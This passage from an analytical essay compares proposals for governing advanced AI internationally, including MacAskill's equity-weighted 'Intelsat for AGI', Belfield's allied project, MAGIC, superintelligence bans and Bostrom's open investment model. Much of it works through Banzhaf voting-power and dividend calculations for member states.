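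Several existing AI agreements also tie membership to political values. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* cites the OECD's AI principles, the Council of Europe's convention and the G7's Hiroshima code, all of which link AI governance to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. MacAskill applies such a test less strictly, since China could join the body he proposes as an ordinary member.

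The nine founders on his list, though, qualify through intelligence ties or their place in the chip supply chain. Democracy does not explain the selection, since France, Brazil and South Africa hold competitive elections and are not on the list. A preference for democracies is a reason to keep China out of the founding group, but it does not justify excluding Brazil.

### Why not one vote per state, or per person

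Giving each state one vote would treat governments equally, but people in small countries would have far more voting power than people in large ones. MacAskill and Hadshar estimate that around 100 countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. Only about sixty UN members have populations small enough for that, at most a hundredth of the US population, but the general point is right.

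The same standard counts against Intelsat for AGI, because the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people but would hold 52 per cent of the votes. The two authors write about weights that represent countries proportionately, whereas the weights in MacAskill's plan follow investment and bargaining power. If power per person is what matters, the obvious remedy is to weight votes by population, which would end the American majority.

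They object to one person, one vote because populations might grow extremely fast after AGI arrives, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If votes followed population, the country that grew fastest could take over the project. They would therefore fix each country's votes in advance. They admit that fixed votes could become very disproportionate as populations changed, and treat this as another reason to make the first arrangement temporary.

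This danger is real if the assumptions behind it hold, but fixing the votes does not require giving one country most of them. The founders could base votes on each country's population in the year of signing and never update them. Fixing the votes between countries would also leave the problem unsolved within each country. The reader who worried about failures across countries also pointed out that a faction could multiply its own numbers, win control of a member's government and then use that country's votes.

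The remaining argument is that weighting votes towards the United States would make the project more feasible, because the United States would find it more acceptable. This may be a good enough reason to accept the weighting, but it does not give the other members a reason to think that the weighting is fair.

### Temporary terms and promises to outsiders

The arrangement would be temporary. The draft treaty calls for definitive terms within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought argues that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

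The timing is bad for countries that hope for better terms later. If an intelligence explosion gives the project overwhelming power, this could easily happen within those five years, while the United States still has its majority. The United States would then be negotiating away control when that control was most valuable.

MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that a country that expected someone else's project to rule it might steal the model weights, rush its own system without proper safety work, or attack the data centres. The benefits and promises for countries in good standing are meant to make this less tempting, so they want the benefits to be large and the promises to respect outsiders' sovereignty to be credible. However, they are reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. Such a government would have to trust a promise from a body it could not outvote, and if the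 world-government argument is correct, nobody outside the body could enforce that promise.

The founders would have some physical protection against the United States, including switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Countries in good standing would have no such protection.

### Belfield's allied project

Belfield also wants a coalition led by the United States, but he gives its other members less. He proposes an international inspection agency, the "NPT for AI", which would control chip exports, and a joint project to train the most advanced models. The participants would be the United States, allied democracies including Taiwan, and leading AI and chip companies.

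Belfield compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme. The United States led it, and its allies joined in three tiers according to how much they paid, with different access to technology, contracts and aircraft. He concedes that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

He considers unanimity, one vote per state, and the International Monetary Fund's system, which gives more votes to states that contribute more. He expects the United States to reject all three, because each could cause deadlock or let other members outvote it. He thinks the American government would more likely make the decisions itself and notify or consult the other members. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, complain afterwards, and leave if they were unhappy. In MacAskill's plan, they would also hold votes that the United States needed for major decisions.

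Belfield ranks the allied project against private companies and a purely American project on seven qualities. He puts it first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. The low feasibility rank raises a difficulty for MacAskill's plan, under which the United States would give up more control than under Belfield's. The ranking reflects Belfield's own judgement and covers only Western projects. A project could seem more legitimate than those two rivals and still look like a club of rich countries to countries outside it.

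Belfield explicitly avoids banning private developers from training frontier models, so the joint project would have no legal monopoly. Instead, chip makers would sell their best chips to the project first, and might eventually sell them only to the project for a set period. Companies outside the project could build smaller models or adapt the project's. China could not join, because Belfield considers the risk of espionage and theft unacceptable.

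That last step would conflict with his export agreement. If the joint project became the only buyer of the newest chips, a state could meet every safety condition for importing them and still be unable to get any.

Belfield's package is best described as a tiered regime in which several states share the top tier. It would become a monopoly in practice only if the project eventually absorbed its competitors. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI is closer to a pooled monopoly, because one jointly owned body would control all training above the threshold, which applies equally to founders and outsiders. Brazil could buy a share in that body unless the members voted to refuse, but to join Belfield's project it would have to become a close enough ally of the United States.

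## The case against giving any single body the right

MacAskill disagrees with Hausenloy and colleagues about who should run a pooled monopoly, but both proposals would let one body build advanced AI that everyone else is forbidden to build. Their critics object to giving any single body that right. Prohibitionists say nobody should have it. Pluralists want many actors to develop the technology. A third group thinks planning a joint laboratory wastes time that governments need for limits and inspections.

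### A ban with one exception

Prohibitionists argue first that governments would set a compute threshold because nobody knows how to control a system above some level of ability. This problem comes from the technology, so an international laboratory would face it as much as OpenAI or the American military would, and the danger of losing control would be much the same whoever built the system.

Critics of MAGIC's exemption from the training cap argue that it is unjustified wherever the cap is set. If the cap is so low that training above it is certainly safe, governments will want to exceed it in their own projects, and they have no safety reason to leave the work to a common body. If the cap is high enough that training above it might be catastrophic, the common body should not exceed it either. A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend because every government gives up the same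 thing, whereas an exemption requires them all to trust one body's directors, staff and security for as long as it exists.

On this view, the exemption ranks one institution above everyone else. Every member would own part of it, but a state that the others could outvote would still have to live with a danger it had not approved and could not stop.

An exempt laboratory might also weaken the ban on everyone else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Their treaty sets the ceiling on training at 100 times the level at which monitoring starts. At that rate, better algorithms would close the gap in a little over four years, since 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100. Anyone could then match a model trained at today's ceiling while using too little computation to be monitored. Single discoveries can speed this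 up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2. The treaty therefore restricts some research as well as training. A laboratory allowed to advance the frontier would make such discoveries, and the ban would depend on its keeping them secret.

Defenders of a pooled body reply that the danger depends partly on how people build a system, and that competition affects how they build it. A laboratory without rivals can stop when it cannot show that a system is safe, as MAGIC is supposed to do.

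They can also reject the assumption that there is only one line to draw. The Canadian institute CIGI suggests four classes of AI in its framework convention. Low-risk AI would need no international coordination, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Only a joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI. Nobody, apparently including the laboratory, could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safety measures.

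This is a good answer if someone can tell a very high risk from an extreme one before training starts. Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Until it has one, the same dilemma arises at the threshold between very high and extreme risk.

### What changed in Miotti's position

Andrea Miotti co-wrote the proposal for MAGIC and now campaigns for a ban on advanced AI development that would apply to everyone. Judging by the texts, his position has changed, but less than this suggests.

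In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil wrote that MAGIC "would be the world's only artificial general intelligence project". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty from the same autumn, is less clear. It calls the MAGIC proposal "concrete and promising", but its Article II obliges every party to prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, with no stated exception for an international agency. Every country that could host the research agency planned in Article VI would be under that obligation, so the agency could apparently build nothing above the cap until it used its own power to raise the cap. The agency that hoped to build the technology would therefore decide when building it was safe. The draft also does not specify whether lifting the moratorium would free only the agency or private companies as well.

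*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an international prohibition. It argues that states should not want even their own scientists to build superintelligence, because it could defeat any government's forces. The same reasoning would count against a joint laboratory, which the article doesn't propose. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* also calls for an international prohibition. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

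The technical outlook had become bleaker. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis admitted in 2023 that they had little evidence for safer designs, but they thought systems with clear boundaries were theoretically possible. The June 2026 article says there is "no technical solution in sight" for controlling AI far more capable than people. MAGIC's moratorium covers all training above 10²⁴ FLOP outside MAGIC itself, while the article asks for a ban on superintelligence and names no compute limit. That ban would apply to every developer, but perhaps to a smaller range of systems.

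After the change, Miotti still points out that even if a scientist solved the control problem, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution. That was also a reason for giving MAGIC a monopoly.

The June article does not renounce MAGIC, and a short public appeal may leave out the later stages of a plan. *A Narrow Path* had already left work on transformative AI to its last phase. This evidence is at least as consistent with a change of priorities as with a change of principle.

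Legislators in the United States and Britain have since proposed bills to outlaw superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

A ban without exceptions still gives some states more power than others, because a few countries would have most of the means to enforce it. Under Miotti's plan, members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. The most useful export controls are on chips, and he notes that Western countries and like-minded democracies hold the key points in the supply chain.

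### A joint project as the way out of a ban

Scher and colleagues mention a joint project among other people's plans for avoiding a race, but they put the ban first and leave any such project for later because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably act on human values. They think the ban might have to last for decades.

Their list of possible conditions for ending it nevertheless includes "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". Such a project would not have to be jointly owned, so a private company under international inspection might also qualify. The other conditions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation.

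MAGIC would start its research under the moratorium and look for evidence of safety as it went. Under the MIRI treaty, researchers would have to find much of that evidence first, using systems below the ceiling. The treaty's approach is safer if researchers can learn enough about large systems from small ones. If some problems appear only in more capable systems, the halt could go on indefinitely, or governments could approve a project without the evidence they had wanted.

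The treaty also ranks states. It would be governed by an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say that this reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and that a small number of decision-makers would keep the agreement flexible. They expect the council to add states with significant power or leverage over AI development. Kenya would be under the same training limit as China but would have no seat on the council that could change it. Anyone who rejects MAGIC as a privileged class of one needs to explain why a council of two is better. The best explanation is probably that a council that keeps AI weak has less power to abuse than a board that owns the strongest AI in the world, although that difference shrinks once the council can decide who gets to build advanced AI next.

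*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an agreement between the NATO states and China and compares seven types of condition for relaxing it. It assesses each type by whether the condition tracks the real danger, whether states can verify that it has been met, how much sovereignty it preserves, and whether it has a precedent.

As a condition for ending a universal prohibition, a global development project scores high on verification, medium on accuracy, and low on sovereignty and precedent. The project's existence is easy to verify, but it is only indirect evidence that AI has become safe, because the staff would still have to work out when to proceed. They would do so without competitors and under restrictions that the signatories could adjust. Finke assumes that the original limits would continue to bind everyone else, so a pooled monopoly would replace the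 universal prohibition.

Finke warns that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single signatory. States might foresee this and avoid creating the project, in which case the condition for relaxing the limits would never be met. If the agreement also required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limits in force by refusing. For example, if the limits could be relaxed only after both the United States and China had joined, either could hold every other country to the old limits, including countries that had met all their obligations.

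Finke's recommendation avoids making the project a condition. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them and the parties would negotiate over its proposals. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. This protects each signatory's consent, but five years is short by the standards of Scher and colleagues. Finke also suggests that, if unanimity looked too difficult, the treaty could name a subset of signatories whose agreement would be enough, but this would create a new upper rank of states.

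### Selling shares instead of signing a treaty

Pluralists accept that somebody may build AGI, but they do not want one institution to control it. One reason is the world-government argument that there might be nobody outside a successful monopoly strong enough to resist its board. They also worry that if the only laboratory has the wrong theory of safety, no one else will be able to find the mistake. Hausenloy and colleagues partly concede this point, writing that more approaches and research groups would probably speed up progress on safety.

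Under Bostrom's open global investment model, people, pension funds and states around the world could buy shares in one or more regulated companies, which would spread ownership without a treaty organisation. He thinks the world was already fairly close to this in 2025.

His example is an American company called AGI Corp. It has three classes of shares, which carry one, ten and a thousand votes per share. Anyone can buy the ordinary shares. The two stronger classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, with the strongest going to "key parties" as founder shares. Foreign governments may invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The American government promises not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it.

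Bostrom relies on property law because it is older and better tested than any new AI institution. If influential people in many countries own shares, they have a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company. The company and the host government can also restrain each other, whereas in a government project the government holds both kinds of power.

Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several, and that choice matters more than the share structure. With several companies, no single board controls AGI, and competition may pass more of the gains to customers. But a company with rivals close behind could not easily pause, as he acknowledges. With a single company, the United States could refuse licences to its competitors and press other countries to ban theirs. A single company could slow down, but it would again be a monopoly, with shareholders instead of member states.

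Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that open investment is more equal than an American national project. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If one group divides everything equally and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is 1 minus the group's share of the population. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would have a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

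The margin is small, and the comparison is with a project that excludes every other country. A treaty body that gave each person in the world an equal stake would score 0, and one that gave Americans 52 per cent and divided the rest equally among everyone else would score about 0.48. An actual body would divide the rest less evenly and so score higher, but the result still depends heavily on the alternative. Bostrom accepts that a United Nations project could be more inclusive, but he rejects it mainly because the governments and investors with power today have little reason to agree to it, and because it could be slow and hard to secure.

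Votes could also be distributed much less equally than money. If 1 per cent of AGI Corp's shares carried a thousand votes each and the other 99 per cent carried one, the holders of that 1 per cent would cast about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrative, but extra votes for founders would let them keep control while most of the profits went to other people.

Shares are in one way more open to individuals than treaty membership, because a Kenyan could buy one without waiting for Kenya's government to join a treaty. But a shareholder has to pay, while a treaty can give a state a vote simply because it is a state. Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf, which would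 help only if those buyers had the money.

As the host country, the United States would also have powers that no foreign shareholder could buy. It could decide what AGI Corp might build and could restrict sales of its best systems abroad, perhaps even to countries whose citizens owned part of the company. Open investment is therefore likely to be more equal than a purely American project but less equal than a treaty body that divides votes and income by population. Whether it would be more equal than a treaty body with an American majority depends on who can afford the shares and how many votes the shares carry.

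### Several laboratories working together

The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed several cooperating laboratories in different countries, so that a failure or a seizure of power at one would not decide the outcome for everyone. He wants them to work on safer AI systems and on defences against dangerous ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* records his call for an international "humanity defense organization".

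Hausenloy and colleagues allow something similar in their network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They note that researchers could do much of the work remotely, so they could share hardware without all living in one place. The advantage for states is that more of them could host a laboratory and have some practical leverage over the project, though most of the UN's 193 members still could not.

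Prohibitionists would see each new laboratory as another place for an accident. If nine laboratories each had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing control of a system, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. These numbers are invented, and laboratories that checked one another's work might have fewer accidents. But the example shows why the two camps disagree about whether more laboratories would be safer. The risk of an accident rises as more teams gain the ability to cause one, while in MacAskill and Hadshar's model autocracy becomes less likely as more leaders have to cooperate to seize power.

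A network of institutions could require several members to approve each dangerous training run but allow only one to carry it out. That would give some protection against abuse of power without adding builders, but it would lose much of the variety in research that pluralists want.

### Limits and inspectors first

The remaining critics think a joint laboratory solves the wrong problem. They believe the main obstacles to safety are a lack of political will and a lack of enforcement, which more research would not fix. They argue that if the danger might be only months or a few years away, governments should first stop the most dangerous work.

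Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ in whether they would pause the leading companies. Pausing those companies and merging them into one project might make the world safer, but it is unlikely to happen because they compete fiercely and governments have shown little interest in forcing them to merge. A version without a pause is easier to fund, and some European politicians like it because it promises independence from American technology. However, it would probably open years behind the leading companies and try to catch up. Governments could spend a great deal of money and attention on it and only add another AI developer.

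These critics would first set international "red lines", specific AI abilities or uses that nobody may permit, and then create an inspection agency like the IAEA. Leading developers accepted part of this idea in Seoul in 2024, when they promised to define the levels at which severe risks would become intolerable. The promises were voluntary and each company could choose its own levels, so the critics want binding limits and independent inspectors.

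The historical support for this sequence is mixed. The European Union passed its AI Act before officials had settled every technical threshold. But the IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the nuclear non-proliferation treaty opened for signature, so there the institution came first. The ozone agreements began in 1985 with the Vienna Convention, a framework that, as Finke points out, imposed no binding limits on emissions. Binding controls followed two years later. Finke argues that AI is moving too fast for governments to wait in the same way.

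A joint laboratory could operate alongside inspection. CIGI's protocol could include a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a laboratory and a procedure for disputes. As critics argue, negotiating all five would take longer than negotiating limits alone. Governments could sign the limits first and leave the laboratory for a later protocol, but states that joined for the laboratory's benefits would have only a promise of them until then.

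Other supporters of joint development deny that a new laboratory must remain behind. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose contributors include K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government, argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models and is essential for safeguarding sovereignty. If this is right, joint development would give these countries a capable system of their own, which inspection cannot provide. That would answer the charge of technical weakness, but it would also increase the number of frontier developers, so the complaint about safety priorities would remain.

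Inspection is less open to the equality objection than the nuclear comparison may suggest, because it would intrude most on the strongest states. Under the nuclear treaty, the compulsory inspections fell on states without weapons. An AI inspectorate would spend most of its time where the advanced chips and the leading companies are, chiefly in the United States and China. But if today's leading companies could continue working within the red lines, they would keep their lead, and other countries would depend on them much as before.

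### Where the critics agree and conflict

All these critics deny that joint ownership makes a dangerous system safe. They also expect governments to restrain developers, though Bostrom would leave most of the details to the host country. Prohibitionists and supporters of inspection can agree on more, because a universal ban needs inspectors and a red line could forbid superintelligence outright. They disagree mainly about whether systems short of superintelligence are safe enough to keep improving.

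Prohibitionists and pluralists disagree much more deeply. Pluralists want more developers, which prohibitionists consider the danger, and distrust the kind of central power that a strict prohibition needs. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to gather AI chips into monitored sites, watch training runs and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. But they are comparing a ban with an uncontrolled race, and pluralists could prefer regulated companies with many owners to both.

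No single amendment to the pooled monopoly would satisfy both pluralists and prohibitionists. Splitting the body into several laboratories would ease pluralists' concerns about power, but it would give prohibitionists more exceptions to object to. Opening the body only after a long ban would address much of the prohibitionist case and leave time to build an inspectorate, but pluralists would still object that whoever controlled the body when it opened had no competitor.

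## What a share would give each state in votes and income

If a pooled monopoly makes a bad decision, what a member can do about it depends largely on its vote. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" allocates votes by equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders together 15 per cent, countries in good standing 10 per cent and later buyers 23 per cent.

### Ordinary decisions: one voter decides

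When a decision needs only a simple majority, the United States can outvote all the other members, who together hold 48 per cent of the votes.

The American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a way of measuring voting power in 1965. A voter is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would no longer have enough votes to win without it. If voter *i* is critical to *cᵢ* of all the possible winning coalitions, its Banzhaf index is that count divided by the total for all the voters, *cᵢ* / (*c₁* + *c₂* + … + *cₙ*). The indices of all the voters add up to 1.

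One of Banzhaf's examples was a county board in New York, where a measure needed 58 of the 115 votes to pass. The three largest members had 31, 31 and 28 votes, so any two of them could pass a measure. The fourth member's 21 votes could never change the outcome, so its index was zero even though it held 18 per cent of the votes.

In Intelsat for AGI, a coalition wins an ordinary decision if and only if it includes the United States. No other member is ever critical to the result, so the United States has a voting power index of 1 and everyone else has 0, whether they are Britain, Japan or a country that bought a single share. Even if India bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, its index would still be 0.

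At a United Nations summit on AI in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how poorer countries could get real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A country whose vote has an index of zero would have only a performative seat.

The index measures only voting power. It treats every coalition as equally likely and leaves out persuasion, bargaining and threats to leave. Japan or the Netherlands could gain some influence over an ordinary decision by any of those means, but not through their votes.

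How much this matters depends on which decisions count as ordinary. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for the project's safety policy, which would govern how development proceeds as the AI becomes more capable. It does not list the budget, the price of access to the models, or dividend payments among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently settle all three alone.

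Many countries would have no seat on the board of governors, because Forethought's plan would give seats only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. At most 22 later buyers could hold that much of the 23 per cent open to them, which limits the board to 31 countries even if every founder qualifies. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project had to raise that sum, a seat would cost more than $10 billion.

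### Major decisions: what two-thirds requires

Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes. The United States has 52 per cent, so it needs another 14⅔ percentage points. The other founders have 15 between them.

Together the nine founders have 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need. All other countries have 33 per cent. Blocking a decision takes more than 33⅓ per cent, so they could not do it even if they all voted together. They could if any founder with more than a third of a point joined them. If the eight had equal shares, each would have nearly two points, so any one of them would be enough.

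If the other founders vote as one bloc and the rest of the world as another, the winning coalitions are the United States with the founders, the United States with the rest of the world, and all three together. The United States is critical in all three coalitions, and each of the other blocs is critical in one. The index therefore gives the United States 60 per cent of the voting power and each of the other blocs 20 per cent. The rest of the world has more than twice the founders' votes but the same power, since either bloc can supply the votes the United States lacks.

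This calculation assumes that all the equity carries votes, which may be wrong. The 10 per cent for countries in good standing apparently carries none, and companies, which cannot vote, may buy some or all of the 23 per cent. Excluding non-voting shares raises every other shareholder's percentage of the votes, including that of the United States.

| Equity that carries votes | United States | Other founders | Later buyers | Good standing | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
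|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 15% | 23% | 10% | No |
| All except the good-standing share | 57.8% | 16.7% | 25.6% | None | No |
| All except the later buyers' share | 67.5% | 19.5% | None | 13.0% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 22.4% | None | None | Yes |

If only the good-standing share loses its votes, the United States needs about 9 more points. Five average founders could supply them, or one wealthy buyer with a little over a third of the shares on sale. The United States could then replace the other founders' votes with somebody else's.

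If companies buy all of the 23 per cent as well, the United States has 52 of the 67 voting shares, or about 78 per cent, and its index on major decisions rises to 1, the same as on ordinary ones. If the good-standing share is not voted, the United States has two-thirds of the vote on its own unless countries buy more than 11 of the 23 points.

The project may also start in this position, because it would sell the 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs. Before the first sale, the founders would hold all the voting equity, except perhaps the good-standing share. The table shows that the United States passes two-thirds with or without that share. The founders could prevent this by counting unsold shares as votes against a proposal. The draft does not provide for that, and one of the early decisions is which company will build AGI.

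### The missing sentence

Under the rule in MacAskill's main text, six of the nine founders must also agree, which would prevent this. The United States would have to persuade five of the other eight, and any four of them could stop it.

The effect on the index is large. Suppose only founders vote, so the United States has 78 per cent of the votes. A proposal passes if the United States and at least five of the other eight founders support it. There are 93 such coalitions, and the United States is critical in all of them. Each other founder is critical in 35, those that include it and exactly four others besides the United States. The total is 93 + 8 × 35 = 373. The United States therefore has an index of 93/373, or about 25 per cent, and each other founder has about 9 per cent.

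The founders' rule therefore lowers the American index from 100 to 25 per cent without changing anyone's equity. The United States keeps its veto, because the others have only 22 per cent of the votes, but it can no longer act alone.

The voting clause in the draft treaty omits this rule, perhaps by oversight. Amendments to the treaty are major decisions, so under this clause the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself, including the definition of a major decision, whenever it had two-thirds of the votes.

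Restoring the rule would protect only the founders. Brazil, for example, could buy 5 per cent of the project and still not be included in that count.

### Income for India, Bhutan and the United States

A state without a meaningful vote might still accept the plan because of the money. The plan divides half of the good-standing share equally among countries and the other half by population. Suppose the project makes a $1 trillion profit in a year and pays it all out, and all 184 UN members outside the founding group are in good standing. Their combined population is about 7.4 billion.

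The equal half gives each of the 184 states about 0.027 per cent of the profit (5 per cent divided by 184). India, with 1.46 billion people, gets about 0.98 per cent more from the population half, for a total of roughly 1 per cent. Bhutan, with about 800,000 people, gets almost nothing from the population half, so its total is just under 0.028 per cent.

| | Share of profit | Income from $1 trillion | Income per person |
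|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520 billion | About $1,500 |
| Other eight founders together | 15% | $150 billion | About $360 |
| Bhutan | 0.028% | $280 million | About $350 |
| India | 1.0% | $10 billion | About $7 |

An American's share is more than 200 times an Indian's. A Bhutanese citizen's share is about as large as that of the average person in Japan or Germany, although Bhutan invested nothing.

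The gap between Bhutan and India comes from the half that is divided equally among states. If the whole 10 per cent were divided by population, everyone outside the founding group would get about $13. If it were all divided equally among states, Bhutan would get about $680 a head and India 37 cents. MacAskill's formula falls between treating states as equals and treating people as equals, and it gives India about half of what it would get if the division were by population alone. The American figure is the same in every version, because they all divide the same 10 per cent.

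The comparison with the United States should also account for cost, because founders pay for their equity while countries in good standing get theirs free. If the holders of the other 90 per cent cover the whole cost, the United States, with 52 of those 90 percentage points, pays about 58 per cent of it. Suppose the project costs $1 trillion and eventually returns $1.1 trillion. The United States contributes $578 billion and gets back $572 billion, a loss of about $6 billion. India contributes nothing and gets $11 billion. If the project returns $10 trillion instead, the United States gains more than $13,000 per person after subtracting its contribution, and India gains $69 per person.

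The plan is generous to outsiders if AGI is an ordinary investment, but very unequal if AGI is as valuable as its developers expect. MacAskill designed the project for a world where AGI is extremely valuable.

The amount is also less secure than a percentage makes it seem. Countries in good standing receive a fraction of the profits, but the United States would apparently decide by ordinary vote how much profit there was. It could spend the income on the next training run, or sell access so cheaply that most of the gains went to users rather than shareholders. Neither choice need be hostile, and cheap access might be worth more to India than $7 a head. But a state that relied on its dividend would have no vote on whether to pay one. Under the draft, outsiders would also receive "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", which might one day be worth more than the dividend, but there is no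 formula for calculating that share.

It is also unclear which states share the 10 per cent. Members are supposed to receive the benefits of good standing in addition to their own. If those benefits include this money, the founders also receive part of the outsiders' 10 per cent, and India's total falls to about 0.92 per cent.

### The same decision under other voting rules

MacAskill's weights are one choice among many. Posner, in *Voting rules in international organizations*, describes a "bewildering variety" of rules in use. The differences between these rules are easiest to see in a single decision, such as whether the common body should deploy a new model.

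In one hypothetical vote on it, the nine founders are in favour and the other 184 UN members are against. In another, every country except the United States is in favour. The equity rule is assumed to take the form most favourable to outsiders, in which all equity carries voting rights and countries hold all of it.

| Rule | Founders for, everyone else against | Everyone for except the United States |
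|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes by equity | Passes, with 67% | Fails, with 48% |
| One state, one vote; simple majority | Fails, with 9 of 193 | Passes, with 192 of 193 |
| Votes by population; simple majority | Fails, with about 9% | Passes, with about 96% |
| Double majority: 55% of states with 65% of people | Fails on both counts | Passes on both counts |
| Veto for each permanent member of the Security Council | Fails, since China, France and Russia object | Fails, since the United States objects |

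The equity rule is the only one of the five that lets nine countries deploy the model over the objection of everyone else.

Giving each state one vote puts sovereign equality into practice. CERN does this for most decisions, although its members pay according to their national income. The rule works there among a small group of broadly similar countries, none of which has to give up its own physics research. In a body that included every UN member, the 97 least populous states would hold a majority of the votes with less than 5 per cent of the world's people.

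Weighting by population counts people equally when allotting votes to their governments. But each government would cast its country's votes as a block, so the millions of Indians who disagreed with their government would still add to its weight. The seven most populous countries would together hold a slim majority of the votes.

A double majority combines both ideas by counting states and population. The Council of the European Union makes most of its decisions this way, requiring at least 55 per cent of members, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. Applied to the world, the same rule would require 107 states with 65 per cent of the world's people. Large and small states would need each other's votes to pass anything. India and China together have about 35 per cent of the world's people, so they could block any proposal with one more partner. The United States could not block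 anything alone, so Washington would probably reject the rule.

Vetoes create equality only among the great powers. The Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes, with no permanent member against. If every vote is counted as a yes or a no, each of the five permanent members has a Banzhaf index of about 16.7 per cent and each of the ten elected members about 1.7 per cent. The other 178 UN members have no vote there. A veto protects each great power from the others but leads to frequent deadlock. For an AI laboratory, deadlock could be an advantage if it meant that nobody deployed a dangerous model, but a serious problem if the five had to agree before switching one off.

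Voting by equity counts every dollar invested the same, which is the sense in which shareholders are equal. This has little to do with the equality of states or people, so it does not address the equality objection.

### Blocking a decision without being able to make one

International lenders also weight votes by money, so they might seem to support MacAskill's arrangement. They do so only in part.

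The International Monetary Fund (IMF) approves loans and many other matters by simple majority but requires 70 or 85 per cent of the votes for major decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, which is enough to block any decision that needs 85 per cent but far too few to approve a loan alone. The World Bank's main lending arm also requires 85 per cent to amend its charter. The American share there was 16.05 per cent in April 2026, according to *United States*, the World Bank's page of official voting figures. The other members' combined 83.95 per cent is therefore about one point too few to amend the charter without American support.

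The United States accepted that position deliberately. It has let its share fall over the years to admit new members and to cut its financial commitment, while protecting its veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026).

A state thus needs far fewer votes to stop a decision than to make one. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 per cent is enough for a veto. If the United States only wanted to avoid being outvoted on major decisions, it could give up 18 of its 52 percentage points. It would then need partners for ordinary decisions, as it does at the IMF. The extra 18 points let it make those decisions alone, and anyone defending the 52 per cent share has to explain why it needs that power.

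MacAskill answers by citing speed and feasibility, and Belfield also expects the United States to reject the IMF's system. They may be right, since a lending decision matters much less to American security than control of AGI would. But the United States has belonged to the IMF for eighty years even though the other members can outvote it on most loans, so its governments do not always insist on a majority.

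Voting rules used by other international bodies could soften the weighting. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes several of them, though it is a rough survey that relies partly on language models.

- The IMF divides about 5 per cent of its votes equally. Intelsat for AGI divides the same proportion of its equity equally among outsiders, but apparently as income only.
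- The World Bank's investment-insurance arm adjusts its votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals.
- ITER, the fusion project, gives the European Union about 45 per cent of the votes and no other member more than about 10. The members must be unanimous on the budget, the division of costs, new members and amendments.
- The council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep-sea floor, divides its members into groups with different interests. Important decisions need two-thirds of the whole and a majority in each group. Distributing the benefits requires unanimity.

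The seabed rule is close to what MacAskill already offers the founders. He could extend it by also requiring most other member countries to consent to major decisions. The United States would keep its veto and its control of daily business. Countries outside the founding group, such as Brazil and India, could stop a deployment if enough of them agreed, which they cannot do with their present shares. The project would move more slowly as a result.

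Forethought's survey also gives a reason for the United States to want this. It links weighted voting to lower compliance by members, and a ban on training large models depends on compliance. The evidence comes from general studies of international organisations, so it may not apply to AI, but a government that could not affect a decision has less reason to help enforce it.

### An assembly of people chosen by lot

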